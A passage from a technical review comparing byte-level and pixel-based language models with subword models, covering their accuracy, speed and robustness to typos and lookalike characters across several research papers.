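The English predictions recovered within the first 100 steps, but the Chinese ones took nearly all of training. After the first stage, the model couldn't translate any of 12 English technical terms into Chinese, but it learned all 12 during the second stage. Training took 178.6 hours on eight H200 processors. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this required about as much computation as Bolmo's conversion, despite using far less text.

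They tested both models with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| | Original | Bytes | Original, thinking | Bytes, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 96.4 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 93.0 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 92.8 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 95.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 79.4 | 78.1 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 88.1 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 85.4 |
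| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| CUTE | 75.2 | 84.0 | 89.4 | 91.2 |

When the models answered CUTE without thinking, the byte-level model's gains over the original came mainly from editing letters. Its accuracy at substituting letters was 71.2%, compared with 37.2% for the original, and its accuracy at inserting them was 44.2%, compared with 21.2%. Both models could spell every word in the test. With thinking, the original could work through a word letter by letter, and the byte-level model's overall lead fell from 8.8 points to 1.8.

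The gains were larger in Chinese, where the model's EXECUTE score rose from 81.6% to 93.9%. But the model got worse at some tasks that require knowledge of Chinese characters. Its accuracy at choosing a character with the same pronunciation fell from 96.5% to 57.5%, and at counting strokes from 63.0% to 47.0%. The original model had one or more tokens for nearly every common character and could associate facts with them directly, whereas the converted model has to reconstruct each character from three bytes.

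Unlike Minixhofer and colleagues with Olmo 3, Zhang and colleagues did not train the original Qwen on the same data for comparison. The dictionary entries may therefore explain part of the improvement in character manipulation, even though the training data contained no CUTE-style exercises.

The paper does not test the model on noisy input. Because the model reads single bytes, a typo cannot affect token boundaries, so it would suit such a test, especially as the original model has nearly the same layers. The extra training would still confound a comparison between the two.

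### Where the byte-level layers matter

Both BLT and Bolmo do most of their computation on patches, so only a few layers process individual bytes. *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) tested whether this limits character manipulation. One reason to suspect it does is that some subword models score nearly 100% on EXECUTE in Amharic. Their tokenisers typically have no merged tokens for the Amharic script, so these models process it byte by byte.

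Edman and Fraser trained small English models from scratch, with 12 layers and about 100 million parameters or 24 layers and about 400 million. Some layers processed every byte, and others processed only one position per word. After pre-training, Edman and Fraser trained the models on examples of CUTE tasks, either alone, to measure the best score a design could reach, or as 1% of a mixture with ordinary text, which is closer to how developers train a general model. The table gives results for four of the 24-layer models, with speed relative to the pure byte-level one.

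| Design | CUTE, examples only | CUTE, 1% mixture | Speed when running |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers on bytes | 97.5 | 55.8 | 1.00 |
| 18 word-level layers, alternating with byte-level layers | 91.8 | 44.3 | 1.87 |
| 18 word-level layers, close to the input | 92.0 | 17.8 | 1.87 |
| Subword model | 46.4 | 33.1 | 3.62 |

The design with word-level layers close to the input is the most similar to BLT and Bolmo. It could learn the tasks when trained on them alone, but in the mixture it did worse than the subword model. Alternating the two kinds of layer gave much better results at the same speed.

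Edman and Fraser also examined the two components of a layer separately. Attention moves information between positions, and the feed-forward component processes each position by itself. They started with a 12-layer model in which ten layers worked on words. It scored 0.0% even after training only on CUTE examples. Switching attention in those ten layers to bytes raised the score to 64.0%, while switching the feed-forward components instead raised it to only 1.4%. Models apparently need to compare individual bytes throughout their layers to edit words well.

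These results concern character manipulation, and the same designs may not be best for noisy text. Inserting a letter in the right place requires information about every letter, whereas understanding "doctro" only requires identifying the intended word, for which one vector per word might be enough. BLT's results are consistent with this, since with few byte-level layers it kept a clear lead on noisy HellaSwag but was poor at inserting and deleting letters.

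### The present cost of byte input

The computational overhead of byte input depends mainly on whether a model uses patches. The table compares Bolmo and the converted Qwen, each with the subword model it came from. The two pairs ran on different hardware, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| | Subword | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Bolmo: output, bytes per second | about 150 | about 125 |
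| Bolmo: time to read 72,000 bytes | about 0.8 s | about 1 s |
| Qwen: output, Chinese characters per second | 33.1 | 7.7 |
| Qwen: output, English characters per second | 115.4 | 24.3 |
| Qwen: time to read 65,536 bytes of Chinese | 4.5 s | 29.6 s |

The converted Qwen takes as many steps per second as the original, but each step produces only one byte, while a token from the original covers about 1.45 Chinese characters or five English ones. Reading the input slowed down by more than its extra length can explain, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less optimised software. They also trained a small extra component that drafts several bytes at once for the main model to check. This component didn't fit in the memory of the 48-gigabyte processor they used for the table, but on other hardware it made output for a single user about 3.3 times faster. That speedup would bring the converted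 model to 70–80% of the original's speed in Chinese.

Longer patches can make a byte-level model more efficient than a subword model. Bolmo becomes faster than Olmo 3 at about 6.6 bytes per patch, and Pagnoni and colleagues calculate that BLT needs almost 50% fewer operations with patches of 8 bytes. But the BLT in the noise test had patches of about 4.5 bytes in training and shorter ones in the test, so the robustness result and the reduction in operations come from different versions of the model. Minixhofer and colleagues timed several designs and found that fewer operations don't guarantee a proportional gain in speed.

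BLT models need more memory than their names suggest, because the stated sizes leave out the lookup tables for groups of bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues count 10.55 billion parameters in BLT-7B and 4.53 billion in BLT-1B. Looking up a row takes little computation, but the additional parameters may have contributed to BLT's lead over the subword model.

Byte output also introduces errors. A Chinese character is generated as three separate bytes, and one wrong byte can produce a different character or an invalid sequence. In one of Zhang and colleagues' samples, a multiplication sign turned into a geometric shape. Their filter blocks invalid sequences but can't catch a valid character that is wrong. The converted model also tends to repeat itself, with repeated passages in 46% of the answers they sampled. The usual remedy, a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, had no effect because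 nearly every common byte appears within a few steps.

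## Text read as an image: visual translation and PIXEL

A pixel-based model receives a picture of the text instead of tokens, bytes or character codes. People recognise letters by their shapes and can often read words with swapped letters, or with digits in place of letters. A model that also works from shapes might therefore be less sensitive to such noise. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) tested this idea on translation in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*. Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022) then applied the approach to a general language model, PIXEL, in *Language Modelling with Pixels*.

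### From string to patches

PIXEL processes a text in four steps:

1. A renderer draws the text in a fixed font on a strip 16 pixels high and up to 8,464 pixels wide.
2. It cuts the strip into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, called patches. A full strip has 529 of them, and an average English word takes up about three.
3. The model multiplies the 768 colour values in each patch (16 × 16 × 3) by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds information about the patch's position.
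4. The vectors pass through 12 layers of the same general kind as BERT's.

The third step replaces the embedding table. If x is the list of colour values in a patch and E is the matrix, the vector is Ex. When noise changes the colour values by d, the vector becomes E(x + d) = Ex + Ed, so a small change to the picture usually makes a small change to the vector. An embedding table, by contrast, has separate rows for "doctor" and "doct", however similar their spelling.

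The translation model cuts the strip into overlapping slices, each as high as the line of text and starting a few pixels after the previous one. A small convolutional network, simplified from those used to read scanned documents, turns each slice into a vector. The rest is an ordinary translation model, which still outputs subword tokens.

### How errors change the picture

In most fonts, the Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o" look so similar that swapping them hardly changes the pixels, although it changes the tokens and bytes.

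A deletion moves every later letter to the left, while the patch boundaries stay where they are. Suppose that every letter and space is eight pixels wide, so that each patch holds two. The text "doctor is in" gives these patches (␣ marks a space):

do | ct | or | ␣i | s␣ | in

Without the "c", it gives:

do | to | r␣ | is | ␣i | n

Only the first patch is unchanged. A subword tokeniser would split the misspelled "doctor" differently but keep the tokens for "is" and "in". A deletion can therefore change more of a pixel-based model's input than of a subword model's.

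The shifted patches are not unusual, however. In training text, the same word appears at many offsets from the patch boundaries, so the model has to learn to recognise it at all of them, which may be a disadvantage. In *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models*, Lotz, Salesky and colleagues (2023) point out that such renderers produce many almost identical patches. When they drew two characters in each patch, as in the example, PIXEL did better on sentence-level tasks, and a version with 22 million parameters matched the original with 86 million.

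Overlapping slices reduce the effect of a shift. If a slice starts every five pixels, a letter that moves will still appear in some slice within two or three pixels of its old position. With non-overlapping 16-pixel patches, it can be up to eight pixels away. When PIXEL has to label individual words, its renderer avoids the problem by starting each word in a new patch, so a missing letter doesn't change the images of later words.

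### Translating from pictures

Salesky, Etter and Post trained models that read text as images to translate TED talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian, with about 200,000 sentences per language. The baseline was a BPE model whose vocabulary size they tuned for each language. On clean text, the image model scored 1.5 BLEU higher than the baseline for German and 0.4 to 1.3 lower for the other six languages. With millions of training sentences, the image model scored 32.9 and the baseline 33.9 for German, while for Chinese the image model scored 21.3 and the baseline 20.2. *Multilingual Pixel Representations for Translation and Effective Cross-lingual Transfer* (Salesky, Verma and colleagues, 2023) later reported that pixel representations gave better results than subword embeddings in models that translate several languages.

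The noise tests used the TED models, which had been trained only on clean text. One kind of noise swapped two neighbouring letters in a word. Another scrambled all the letters between the first and the last in words of at least four letters. Both came from Belinkov and Bisk, who had used them to show how badly noise affected earlier translation systems. The noise rate per word ranged from 10% to 100%. The table gives BLEU scores with noise in every word long enough for it.

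| | Clean: subword | Image | Swaps: subword | Image | Scrambled: subword | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1 | 31.6 | 2.3 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 13.2 |
| French | 36.7 | 36.2 | 2.4 | 22.0 | 6.9 | 18.3 |
| German | 33.6 | 35.1 | 1.9 | 25.9 | 6.5 | 16.9 |
| Korean | 17.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 12.6 | 14.1 |
| Russian | 25.4 | 25.0 | 5.4 | 18.8 | 4.5 | 11.1 |

In the best-known result, for German text with swapped letters, the image model kept 74% of its score on clean text and the subword model kept 6%. In Arabic, the image model kept only 29%. Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so a swap may change how more than two letters look.

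A swap in every word is far more noise than ordinary typing produces. With swaps in half the words, the German scores were 29.4 for the image model and 13.1 for the subword model. With swaps in 10% of words, the image models only caught up in the languages where they had been slightly behind on clean text. Salesky and colleagues suggest that at this rate, the subword model can still recover the damaged words from context.

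As expected, the image model scored much higher than the subword model when the characters changed but the text looked almost the same. When Latin lookalikes replaced every Cyrillic letter that has one, the image model scored 22.0 in Russian and the subword model 1.6. In Arabic, adding the vowel marks that writers normally leave out changed only a few pixels but broke up the subword tokens, and the image model scored 25.2 and the subword model 1.7.

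Replacing letters with digits, as in "h4nche" for the French "hanche", was much harder for both models. With digits in up to 30% of words, the image model scored more than 5 BLEU higher than the text model in French and German. With digits in every word, neither model scored above 1.2 BLEU. Many of these substitutions are conventions in which the digit doesn't look much like the letter it replaces.

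### What the picture contributes

Unlike the baseline, the image model reads text as pictures and cuts it into overlapping slices. To test the effect of overlap alone, Salesky and colleagues trained a model on overlapping groups of three characters, without drawing them. On clean German, it scored 34.6, close to the image model's 35.1. With swaps in half the words, it scored 10.8, worse than the ordinary subword model, so overlap alone doesn't provide the robustness.

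The image model's benefit could come from the letter shapes or simply from having no fixed vocabulary. A model with a fixed list of three-character groups has no good vector for a group it has rarely or never seen, whereas the image model can compute a vector for any picture. A character-level or byte-level baseline would help to decide between these explanations, but the published results for swaps and scrambling don't include one.

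Salesky and colleagues did test character-level models on two other kinds of noise. With lookalike letters in half the Russian words, the character-level model scored 0.2 BLEU, because the Latin codes were missing from its vocabulary or appeared in contexts it had never seen. The other test used real text, consisting of Reddit comments in French, Japanese and German and patent summaries in Russian:

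| BLEU | French | Japanese | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword | 26.4 | 4.3 | 18.2 | 9.9 |
| Character | 26.7 | 3.7 | 20.7 | 10.3 |
| Image | 26.3 | 5.2 | 20.4 | 10.5 |

On these texts, the image and character-level models performed similarly in every language except Japanese, and in French the image model did no better than even the subword model. The texts are very different from TED talks, so the scores partly measure how well each model handles a new subject and style.

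Training with BPE-dropout improved the subword baseline, which then scored 36.7 on clean German, 1.6 above the image model. Models trained this way stayed ahead when 10% of words had lookalike letters, but fell behind at higher rates. Running a spellchecker first raised the subword model's score on French swaps from 2.4 to 23.8, slightly above the image model's 22.0 without one. In German, the spellchecker didn't help the subword model and lowered the image model's score from 25.9 to 14.1.

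The image model trains more slowly than the subword model because a text produces more slices than subword tokens. Training took twice as long with a slice every ten pixels, and 2.3 times as long for a character-level model. A slice every five pixels gave the best German score but took 3.9 times as long as the subword model. Some German settings failed, scoring below 1 BLEU.

### PIXEL and BERT on clean text

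PIXEL learns from unlabelled text, much as BERT does. Training hides 25% of the renderer's patches, in runs of up to six, so the model often has to reconstruct whole words. A 12-layer encoder processes the visible patches, and an 8-layer decoder predicts the colour values of the hidden ones. The training loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and real values, after adjusting each patch for its brightness and contrast. For a task such as classification, Rust and colleagues replace the decoder with a small classifier and fine-tune the model on examples.

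PIXEL's training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.1 billion words in all. BERT's was nearly the same, with 3.3 billion words. PIXEL's encoder has 86 million parameters and BERT has 110 million, partly because BERT needs a vocabulary table. Each score in the results table is an average over five fine-tuning runs.

| Task | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average | 80.0 | 74.1 |
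| MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks | 84.0 | 78.1 |
| SST-2, one of the GLUE tasks | 92.6 | 89.6 |
| CoLA, one of the GLUE tasks (judging grammar) | 60.3 | 38.4 |
| Finding answers in English passages (F1) | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, English | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, Korean | 60.0 | 94.2 |
| Part-of-speech tagging, Coptic | 26.5 | 96.0 |

PIXEL did worse than BERT on English, especially on tasks that depend on meaning. It almost matched BERT at part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Its large lead in Korean and Coptic came mainly from gaps in BERT's vocabulary. BERT's tokeniser turned 85% of the Korean tokens and 94% of the Coptic ones into the "unknown" token, while PIXEL could draw them all as images and process them.

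### The Zeroé attacks

Rust and colleagues tested robustness with Zéroe, a benchmark that Eger and Benz (2020) introduced in *From Hero to Zéroe*. It contains ten ways of damaging a word, most of them chosen because people can still read the result. Eger and Benz call these changes attacks, but they apply them at random and don't search for the most harmful one.

They tested RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, after fine-tuning it on clean text. The tasks included part-of-speech tagging and SNLI, an English dataset with the same three-way question as XNLI. They added noise to 20%, 50% or 80% of words. The last column gives approximate losses at the 80% noise rate, as a share of the clean score.

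| Attack | "The doctor" might become | RoBERTa's loss at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic respelling | the doktor | At most 10% |
| Truncation | th docto | About 20% |
| Joined words | thedoctor | More than truncation on SNLI; not used for tagging |
| Keyboard typos | the doctir | In the middle of the range |
| Inner shuffle | the dtocor | In the middle of the range |
| Natural misspellings | the docter | 40% on tagging, 50% on SNLI |
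| Removed vowels | the dctr | 50% on tagging, 55% on SNLI |
| Full shuffle | hte rtodoc | Among the largest |
| Inserted symbols | the do;ct;or | Over 80% on tagging |
| Lookalike characters | the dοctοr (Greek "ο") | Below the level of guessing on SNLI |

To test PIXEL, Rust and colleagues replaced the lookalikes with a stricter set of easily confused characters from the Unicode standard. They added the noise to both the fine-tuning and test data. They report accuracy under each attack only in graphs, and each result comes from a single run.

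In part-of-speech tagging, PIXEL's advantage over BERT was largest on the confusable characters, where its accuracy stayed above 92% while BERT's fell to 38%. Most of the other attacks had little effect on either model, so PIXEL's advantage there was small.

On SNLI, the attacks lowered the accuracy of both PIXEL and BERT. PIXEL lost less at high noise rates, and Rust and colleagues describe it as more robust to most of the attacks. The size of the difference varied by attack.

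BERT's good results on tagging are surprising after RoBERTa's large losses. Fine-tuning on the noise probably explains part of the difference. When Eger and Benz trained RoBERTa on the same attack they tested it with, its tagging score recovered by up to 40 points. A recovery of that size would still leave a large loss from inserted symbols, so the two teams' tests may also have differed in other ways. Eger and Benz consider such training unrealistic, because a defender rarely knows which attack to expect.

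Fine-tuning may have helped BERT less with confusable characters because its vocabulary lacks many of them. If the tokeniser replaces a whole word with the "unknown" token, fine-tuning cannot recover the spelling. The 54-point gap would then result mostly from missing characters, and byte fallback might close much of it without rendering text as images.

PIXEL's 92% is also weaker evidence of visual recognition than it seems, because a model can learn to tag unfamiliar shapes during fine-tuning. In another experiment, Rust and colleagues fine-tuned and tested PIXEL on text in a font that draws each letter as a picture of an object or animal. The letter shapes from its original training were useless here, but it still tagged 93.9% of words correctly. The picture font is easier in one respect, since it always draws a given letter the same way.

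Lookalike characters cause PIXEL little trouble, but even a slight change of font can lower its accuracy, a weakness that subword models don't have. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 89.6% in its original font, 84.2% in a similar font with serifs and 72.9% in the picture font, even with fine-tuning on each.

### Typos that PIXEL had not seen

*Beyond Clean Accuracy* provides a better test of ordinary typing errors. The study fine-tuned PIXEL and BERT on 24,000 clean examples per task, then added simulated typos to the test data only. At a 40% typo rate, PIXEL's accuracy fell by a relative 3.5% on SST-2 and 7.2% on MNLI, while BERT's fell by 20.4% and 23.7%. The typos made BERT's input about 29% longer and PIXEL's about 1% shorter.

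However, PIXEL was less accurate on clean text. In a related experiment with 20,000 MNLI examples, BERT scored 76.8% on clean English and PIXEL 65.7%. If the clean MNLI scores were similar in the typo experiment, the typos would have left BERT at about 59% and PIXEL at about 61%. Guessing gives 33%, so PIXEL's lead over chance would have shrunk by 15% and BERT's by 42%. PIXEL's robustness is therefore not just a side effect of its low clean score, but it would be the better choice for English only if the text were very noisy.

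These results also apply only to runs in which fine-tuning worked. In a test on MNLI, BERT learned the task in all ten runs at each of six learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. PIXEL learned it in nine runs out of ten at one learning rate and in none at a rate 25% higher. When PIXEL succeeded, it typically needed 21 passes through the data to reach its best score, compared with three for BERT. *Pixology*, by Tatariya, Araujo and colleagues, likewise describes PIXEL as robust to spelling noise but weaker than BERT in most other respects.

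The main strength of the comparison is that PIXEL and BERT were trained on the same text, so neither had the advantage of reading more misspellings. But that text came from Wikipedia and published books, which contain few typos, so BERT may be unusually fragile for a subword model. The models were also trained on different tasks, PIXEL to predict the colours of pixels and BERT to predict tokens. The noise tests didn't include a character-level or byte-level model trained on the same text, so they can't show whether images work better than bytes.

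None of these tests required PIXEL to write an answer, because its decoder produces pixels and can't be used to generate words. More recent pixel-based models, such as the one in *MIXAR* (2026), can generate text.

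## Pixel-based models that generate text, 2025 and 2026

A pixel-based model can classify a text by choosing among a few labels, but writing text requires choosing among all possible next words, and the model has no vocabulary to choose from. Developers have found two solutions. The model can draw the next piece of text for other software to read, or it can take images as input and produce ordinary tokens, as the translation model of Salesky and colleagues did.

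### Drawing the next word

Tai, Liao and colleagues (2024) built PIXAR, the first language model that both reads and writes pixels. It has 113 million parameters and was trained on the same text as PIXEL. It reads a strip of black and white pixels and predicts the next 128.

PIXAR has difficulty generating readable text because it predicts each pixel separately. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to come next. A subword model gives each token a probability of 50%, and picking either one produces a word. PIXAR's best prediction is the average of the two pictures, with a probability of 100% for pixels that are black in both and 50% for pixels that are black in only one. Rounding these probabilities to black or white gives a shape that is neither word. PIXAR then has to continue from this unreadable output, so the errors build up.

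Tai and colleagues reduced the problem with 200 steps of adversarial training. A copy of PIXAR learned to tell real patches from generated ones, while PIXAR learned to produce patches the copy would class as real. Two text-recognition programs then read the output, and an answer counted as correct if either found the right word. The table gives accuracy on two tasks. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage, and in bAbI, it works out where a person is after several moves between rooms.

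| | LAMBADA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|
| PIXAR, before adversarial training | 5.7% | 11.1% |
| PIXAR, after adversarial training | 13.8% | 19.6% |
| GPT-2 | 17.1% | 26.8% |

The share of LAMBADA outputs that began with a recognisable English word rose from 55% to 82%, so almost a fifth still did not. A slightly smaller version of PIXAR matched PIXEL on GLUE (74.2 against 74.1), so its difficulty was with writing text rather than reading it. When Tai and colleagues replaced letters in the prompts with lookalikes, both PIXAR and GPT-2 lost accuracy, but PIXAR was more robust at high replacement rates.

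### One picture per word

Producing tokens avoids unreadable output but makes training harder to set up. At each position, a generative model receives one token and learns to predict the next. An image patch may hold half a word, or the end of one word and the start of another, so it has no single correct next token.

Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, solve this by drawing each word separately. Their model processes text in four steps:

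1. A BPE tokeniser with 32,001 entries splits the text. The "words" are therefore really subword tokens.
2. An adaptive renderer draws each token in its own image, 20 pixels high and 50 wide. It enlarges short tokens and shrinks long ones to suit the fixed size.
3. A linear projector multiplies the image's 1,000 pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector of 768 numbers.
4. Twelve layers of the Llama design process the vectors and predict the next token.

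Yang and colleagues draw every token in the vocabulary in advance, so the model can look up each picture by its token ID. The projector needs only about 770,000 weights, compared with 24.6 million for the ordinary embedding table in the baseline, which has the same tokeniser and layers. They trained both models on English Wikipedia and books for 100,000 steps, which took five hours on one processor.

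The noise test replaced characters in the English LAMBADA passages with lookalikes from PIXAR's list at a given rate. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average negative log-likelihood. A perplexity of 100 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 100 equally likely tokens.

| Characters replaced | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
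| Token embeddings | 269 | 18,581 | 46,543 | 63,840 | 79,457 |
| Word images | 139 | 185 | 242 | 311 | 485 |

The enormous apparent advantage for images in these figures depends on an unrealistic assumption. Yang and colleagues gave the image model noisy text divided where the tokeniser had divided the clean text. If "doctor" is one token, the model received "dоctor" with a Cyrillic "о" as a single picture that looked almost the same. In real use, the tokeniser would break the misspelled word into fragments, and the renderer would draw each fragment in a separate image, at a larger size because it is shorter. The test therefore removes the change in segmentation that makes typos harmful to subword models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave the problem for future work.

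The two models may also have been predicting different things. The image model can only output tokens from its vocabulary, which probably has no entry for "dоctor", so it presumably had to predict the clean token. The baseline presumably had to predict the fragments. At 20% noise and above, the baseline's perplexity is higher than the 32,001 it would get by giving every token the same probability, so it must have given the correct tokens very low probabilities.

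In a second test, on the film-review task SST-2, Yang and colleagues kept each model fixed and trained only a small classifier on its final state. As noise increased, accuracy fell by 0.3 for the image model and 0.6 for the baseline. Whether those drops are absolute or relative, the baseline would have ended at 40% or less, while guessing gives about 50%. This makes the size of the gap doubtful, though the image model still did better.

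The claims about other languages are weaker still. On a set of translated texts, the image model had a perplexity of 7,606 in Chinese, compared with 424,341 for the baseline. But neither model had learned any Chinese, and 7,606 is far too high to be useful. In Russian, both did worse than if they had given every option equal probability.

### How MIXAR learns to write

*MIXAR* returns to generating pixels and extends PIXAR to eight languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Its patches are 32 pixels square because Chinese characters are illegible in PIXAR's 8-pixel patches. The two main versions have 116 million and 477 million parameters.

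The first stage of training is the same as PIXAR's and produces the same blurred output. For the second stage, the team found adversarial training so unstable that it took 44 runs to get one that didn't make the model worse. They replaced it with reinforcement learning, using a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Starting from the beginning of a random word, the model draws 8 or 16 possible continuations, and each receives a reward:

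reward = d × realness + (1 − d) × (0.7 × exact patches + 0.3 × matching pixels)

Realness is a second network's estimate of how likely the patches are to be real text. The other two terms are the shares of patches and pixels that match the true continuation, and d sets the balance between realness and these two terms. If d is 0.5 and a continuation has a realness of 0.9, with a third of its patches and 95% of its pixels correct, its reward is 0.45 + 0.5 × (0.23 + 0.29), or about 0.71. Training makes continuations with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. Because the model trains on its own output, it also learns from mistakes that would otherwise build up.

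The paper is inconsistent about the realness term. It lists d as 0.5 or 0.7 in the settings for the models with large patches, but reports elsewhere that every version of the reward with this term made those models worse.

The second stage raised the 477-million-parameter model's accuracy from 18.8% to 34.6% on English bAbI, and from 7.2% to 15.3% on LAMBADA, averaged over five European languages. The model still could hardly write East Asian scripts, scoring 11.0% on a Japanese translation of bAbI, 1.4% on a Chinese one and 1.0% on a Korean one. A single patch holds a whole Chinese character, or about 1.8 GPT-2 tokens, but only 0.4 tokens of English.

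A large vision-language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read the generated patches. On bAbI it received only those patches, because when it also received the question, it sometimes answered the question itself, which inflated the scores of weak models.

### MIXAR and lookalike letters

The robustness test used English LAMBADA and bAbI. Each letter had a fixed chance, the attack ratio, of being swapped for a homoglyph from a Unicode list of confusable characters. The baselines were the original GPT-2 and MGPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on the same text as MIXAR. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its last column gives the share of clean accuracy each model kept at an attack ratio of 0.1.

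| Task and model | Clean | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Kept at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: GPT-2 | 32.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 26% |
| LAMBADA: MGPT-2 | 26.2 | 15.6 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 27% |
| LAMBADA: MIXAR 116M | 9.2 | 8.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 83% |
| LAMBADA: MIXAR 477M | 13.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 72% |
| bAbI: GPT-2 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 23.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 56% |
| bAbI: MGPT-2 | 38.0 | 24.2 | 14.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 37% |
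| bAbI: MIXAR 116M | 16.6 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 6.4 | 80% |
| bAbI: MIXAR 477M | 34.6 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 11.4 | 3.6 | 54% |

At a ratio of 0.1, the MIXAR models kept 54–83% of their accuracy on clean text, and the tokeniser-based models kept 26–56%. The ranges overlap because GPT-2 kept slightly more of its accuracy on bAbI than the larger MIXAR model did.

The absolute scores are less favourable to MIXAR. At a ratio of 0.05, which damages about a quarter of five-letter words, GPT-2 was the most accurate model on both tasks. On LAMBADA, the larger MIXAR overtook GPT-2 at a ratio of 0.1, but its accuracy was only 9.6%.

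The bAbI results are even less informative. In the translated versions of the test, always naming the most common room would score 18.8%. If the English baseline is similar, the smaller MIXAR did no better than it even on clean text, so its 80% is a share of a score that a fixed answer could match. The larger MIXAR fell to about the baseline at a ratio of 0.1, while GPT-2 was still above it. MIXAR overtook GPT-2 at 0.2, but by then both would have been below the baseline.

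The clean scores are also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, GPT-2 scores 17.1% on LAMBADA and 26.8% on bAbI, the same as in Tai and colleagues' study but far below GPT-2's clean scores in the attack test. MIXAR's clean scores are the same in both places, so the larger MIXAR beats GPT-2 on clean bAbI elsewhere in the paper but loses to it in the attack test. The share of its clean score that each model keeps under attack is always calculated from the attack test's own clean scores, so these shares are at least consistent with one another.

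Even so, the LAMBADA result shows a real difference in how quickly accuracy falls. Unlike BERT in the comparison with PIXEL, GPT-2 has a vocabulary that covers every byte, so it received the lookalike characters as rare tokens, with no information lost, but its accuracy still collapsed. Being able to encode a character does not help a model much if that character hardly ever appeared in the middle of English words in its training data.

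*MIXAR* shows a passage before and after an attack on every possible letter, and the two pictures look nearly the same to a person. Yet with half the letters replaced by lookalikes, the larger MIXAR model's accuracy fell to 1.8% on LAMBADA and 2.2% on bAbI, so small differences in shape must matter to the model. Some lookalikes may also be slightly wider or narrower than the original letters, which would shift everything after them relative to the patch boundaries.

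The choice of fonts kept MIXAR's accuracy from falling further. The team used only substitutes that look like the original letters in the fonts supplied with the model. Lookalikes in unfamiliar fonts lowered its accuracy sharply, as did drawing the whole prompt in a new font. For a subword model, a filter based on the same Unicode list could undo much of this attack and would require far fewer resources than switching to pixels, although standard Unicode normalisation would not be enough.

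### Deletions, insertions and keyboard slips

The papers on PIXAR, MIXAR and the word-image model report robustness results only for lookalike characters, the type of noise that most favours pixel-based models. They report none for deletions, insertions or keyboard slips.

These errors could be much harder for the models. Removing a letter from a strip of text shifts every later letter relative to the patches, as it does for PIXEL. In the word-image model, the effect would stay within one word, but the renderer might draw "docor" slightly larger than "doctor", which would change the position and size of every letter. PIXEL did well on simulated typos in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, so pixel-based models can learn to cope with shifts. However, PIXEL only had to classify the text, while a model that continues misspelled text also has to avoid copying its errors.

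### Prompts given to vision-language models as images

Many large vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can already read text in photographs and scanned documents. Researchers can therefore give such a model a whole prompt as an image and get the answer as ordinary tokens, without training a pixel-based model from scratch. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this on misspelled prompts, including ones with inserted and deleted letters.

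SeeTok draws the prompt in letters seven pixels high. The vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 3 billion parameters, converts the picture into patch vectors and merges every four into one. The language model then receives the merged vectors in place of token vectors. An English prompt needs 4.4 times fewer vectors than tokens, which cut computation by 70% and response time by a third on a set of trivia questions.

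The model was bad at following instructions given as images until Xing and colleagues fine-tuned it on 658,000 examples. Its accuracy on MMLU was 61.9% with text prompts. With image prompts, it was 32.3% before fine-tuning and 52.5% afterwards. They report that SeeTok matches text input on average over five benchmarks (37.8 against 37.3). This result depends on a sentiment task on which SeeTok leads by 15.6 points. On the other four benchmarks, the averages are 36.1 for images and 39.4 for text.

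They used MMLU for the noise test as well, without any training on noisy text:

- **Character noise:** shuffling letters within words in groups of two, three or five, with a probability of 50%, and inserting, deleting or replacing characters, with a probability of 30%.
- **Lookalikes:** replacing 20%, 40% or 60% of letters with similar ones, such as "ê" for "e".
- **Word noise:** deleting, reordering or replacing 20%, 40% or 60% of words.

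SeeTok's accuracy fell less than that of the same model with text input in every condition, and the difference between the two drops grew as noise increased, though Xing and colleagues show the drops only in a graph. These results are the best evidence so far that image input can help a generative model with ordinary spelling errors, but a smaller drop doesn't mean a higher score. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so without added noise, text input was 37 points above chance and SeeTok only 28. Text input could lose nine points more than SeeTok and still be as accurate. The text baseline also appears to be the original model, without the fine-tuning that SeeTok received, so the two differ in more than their input.

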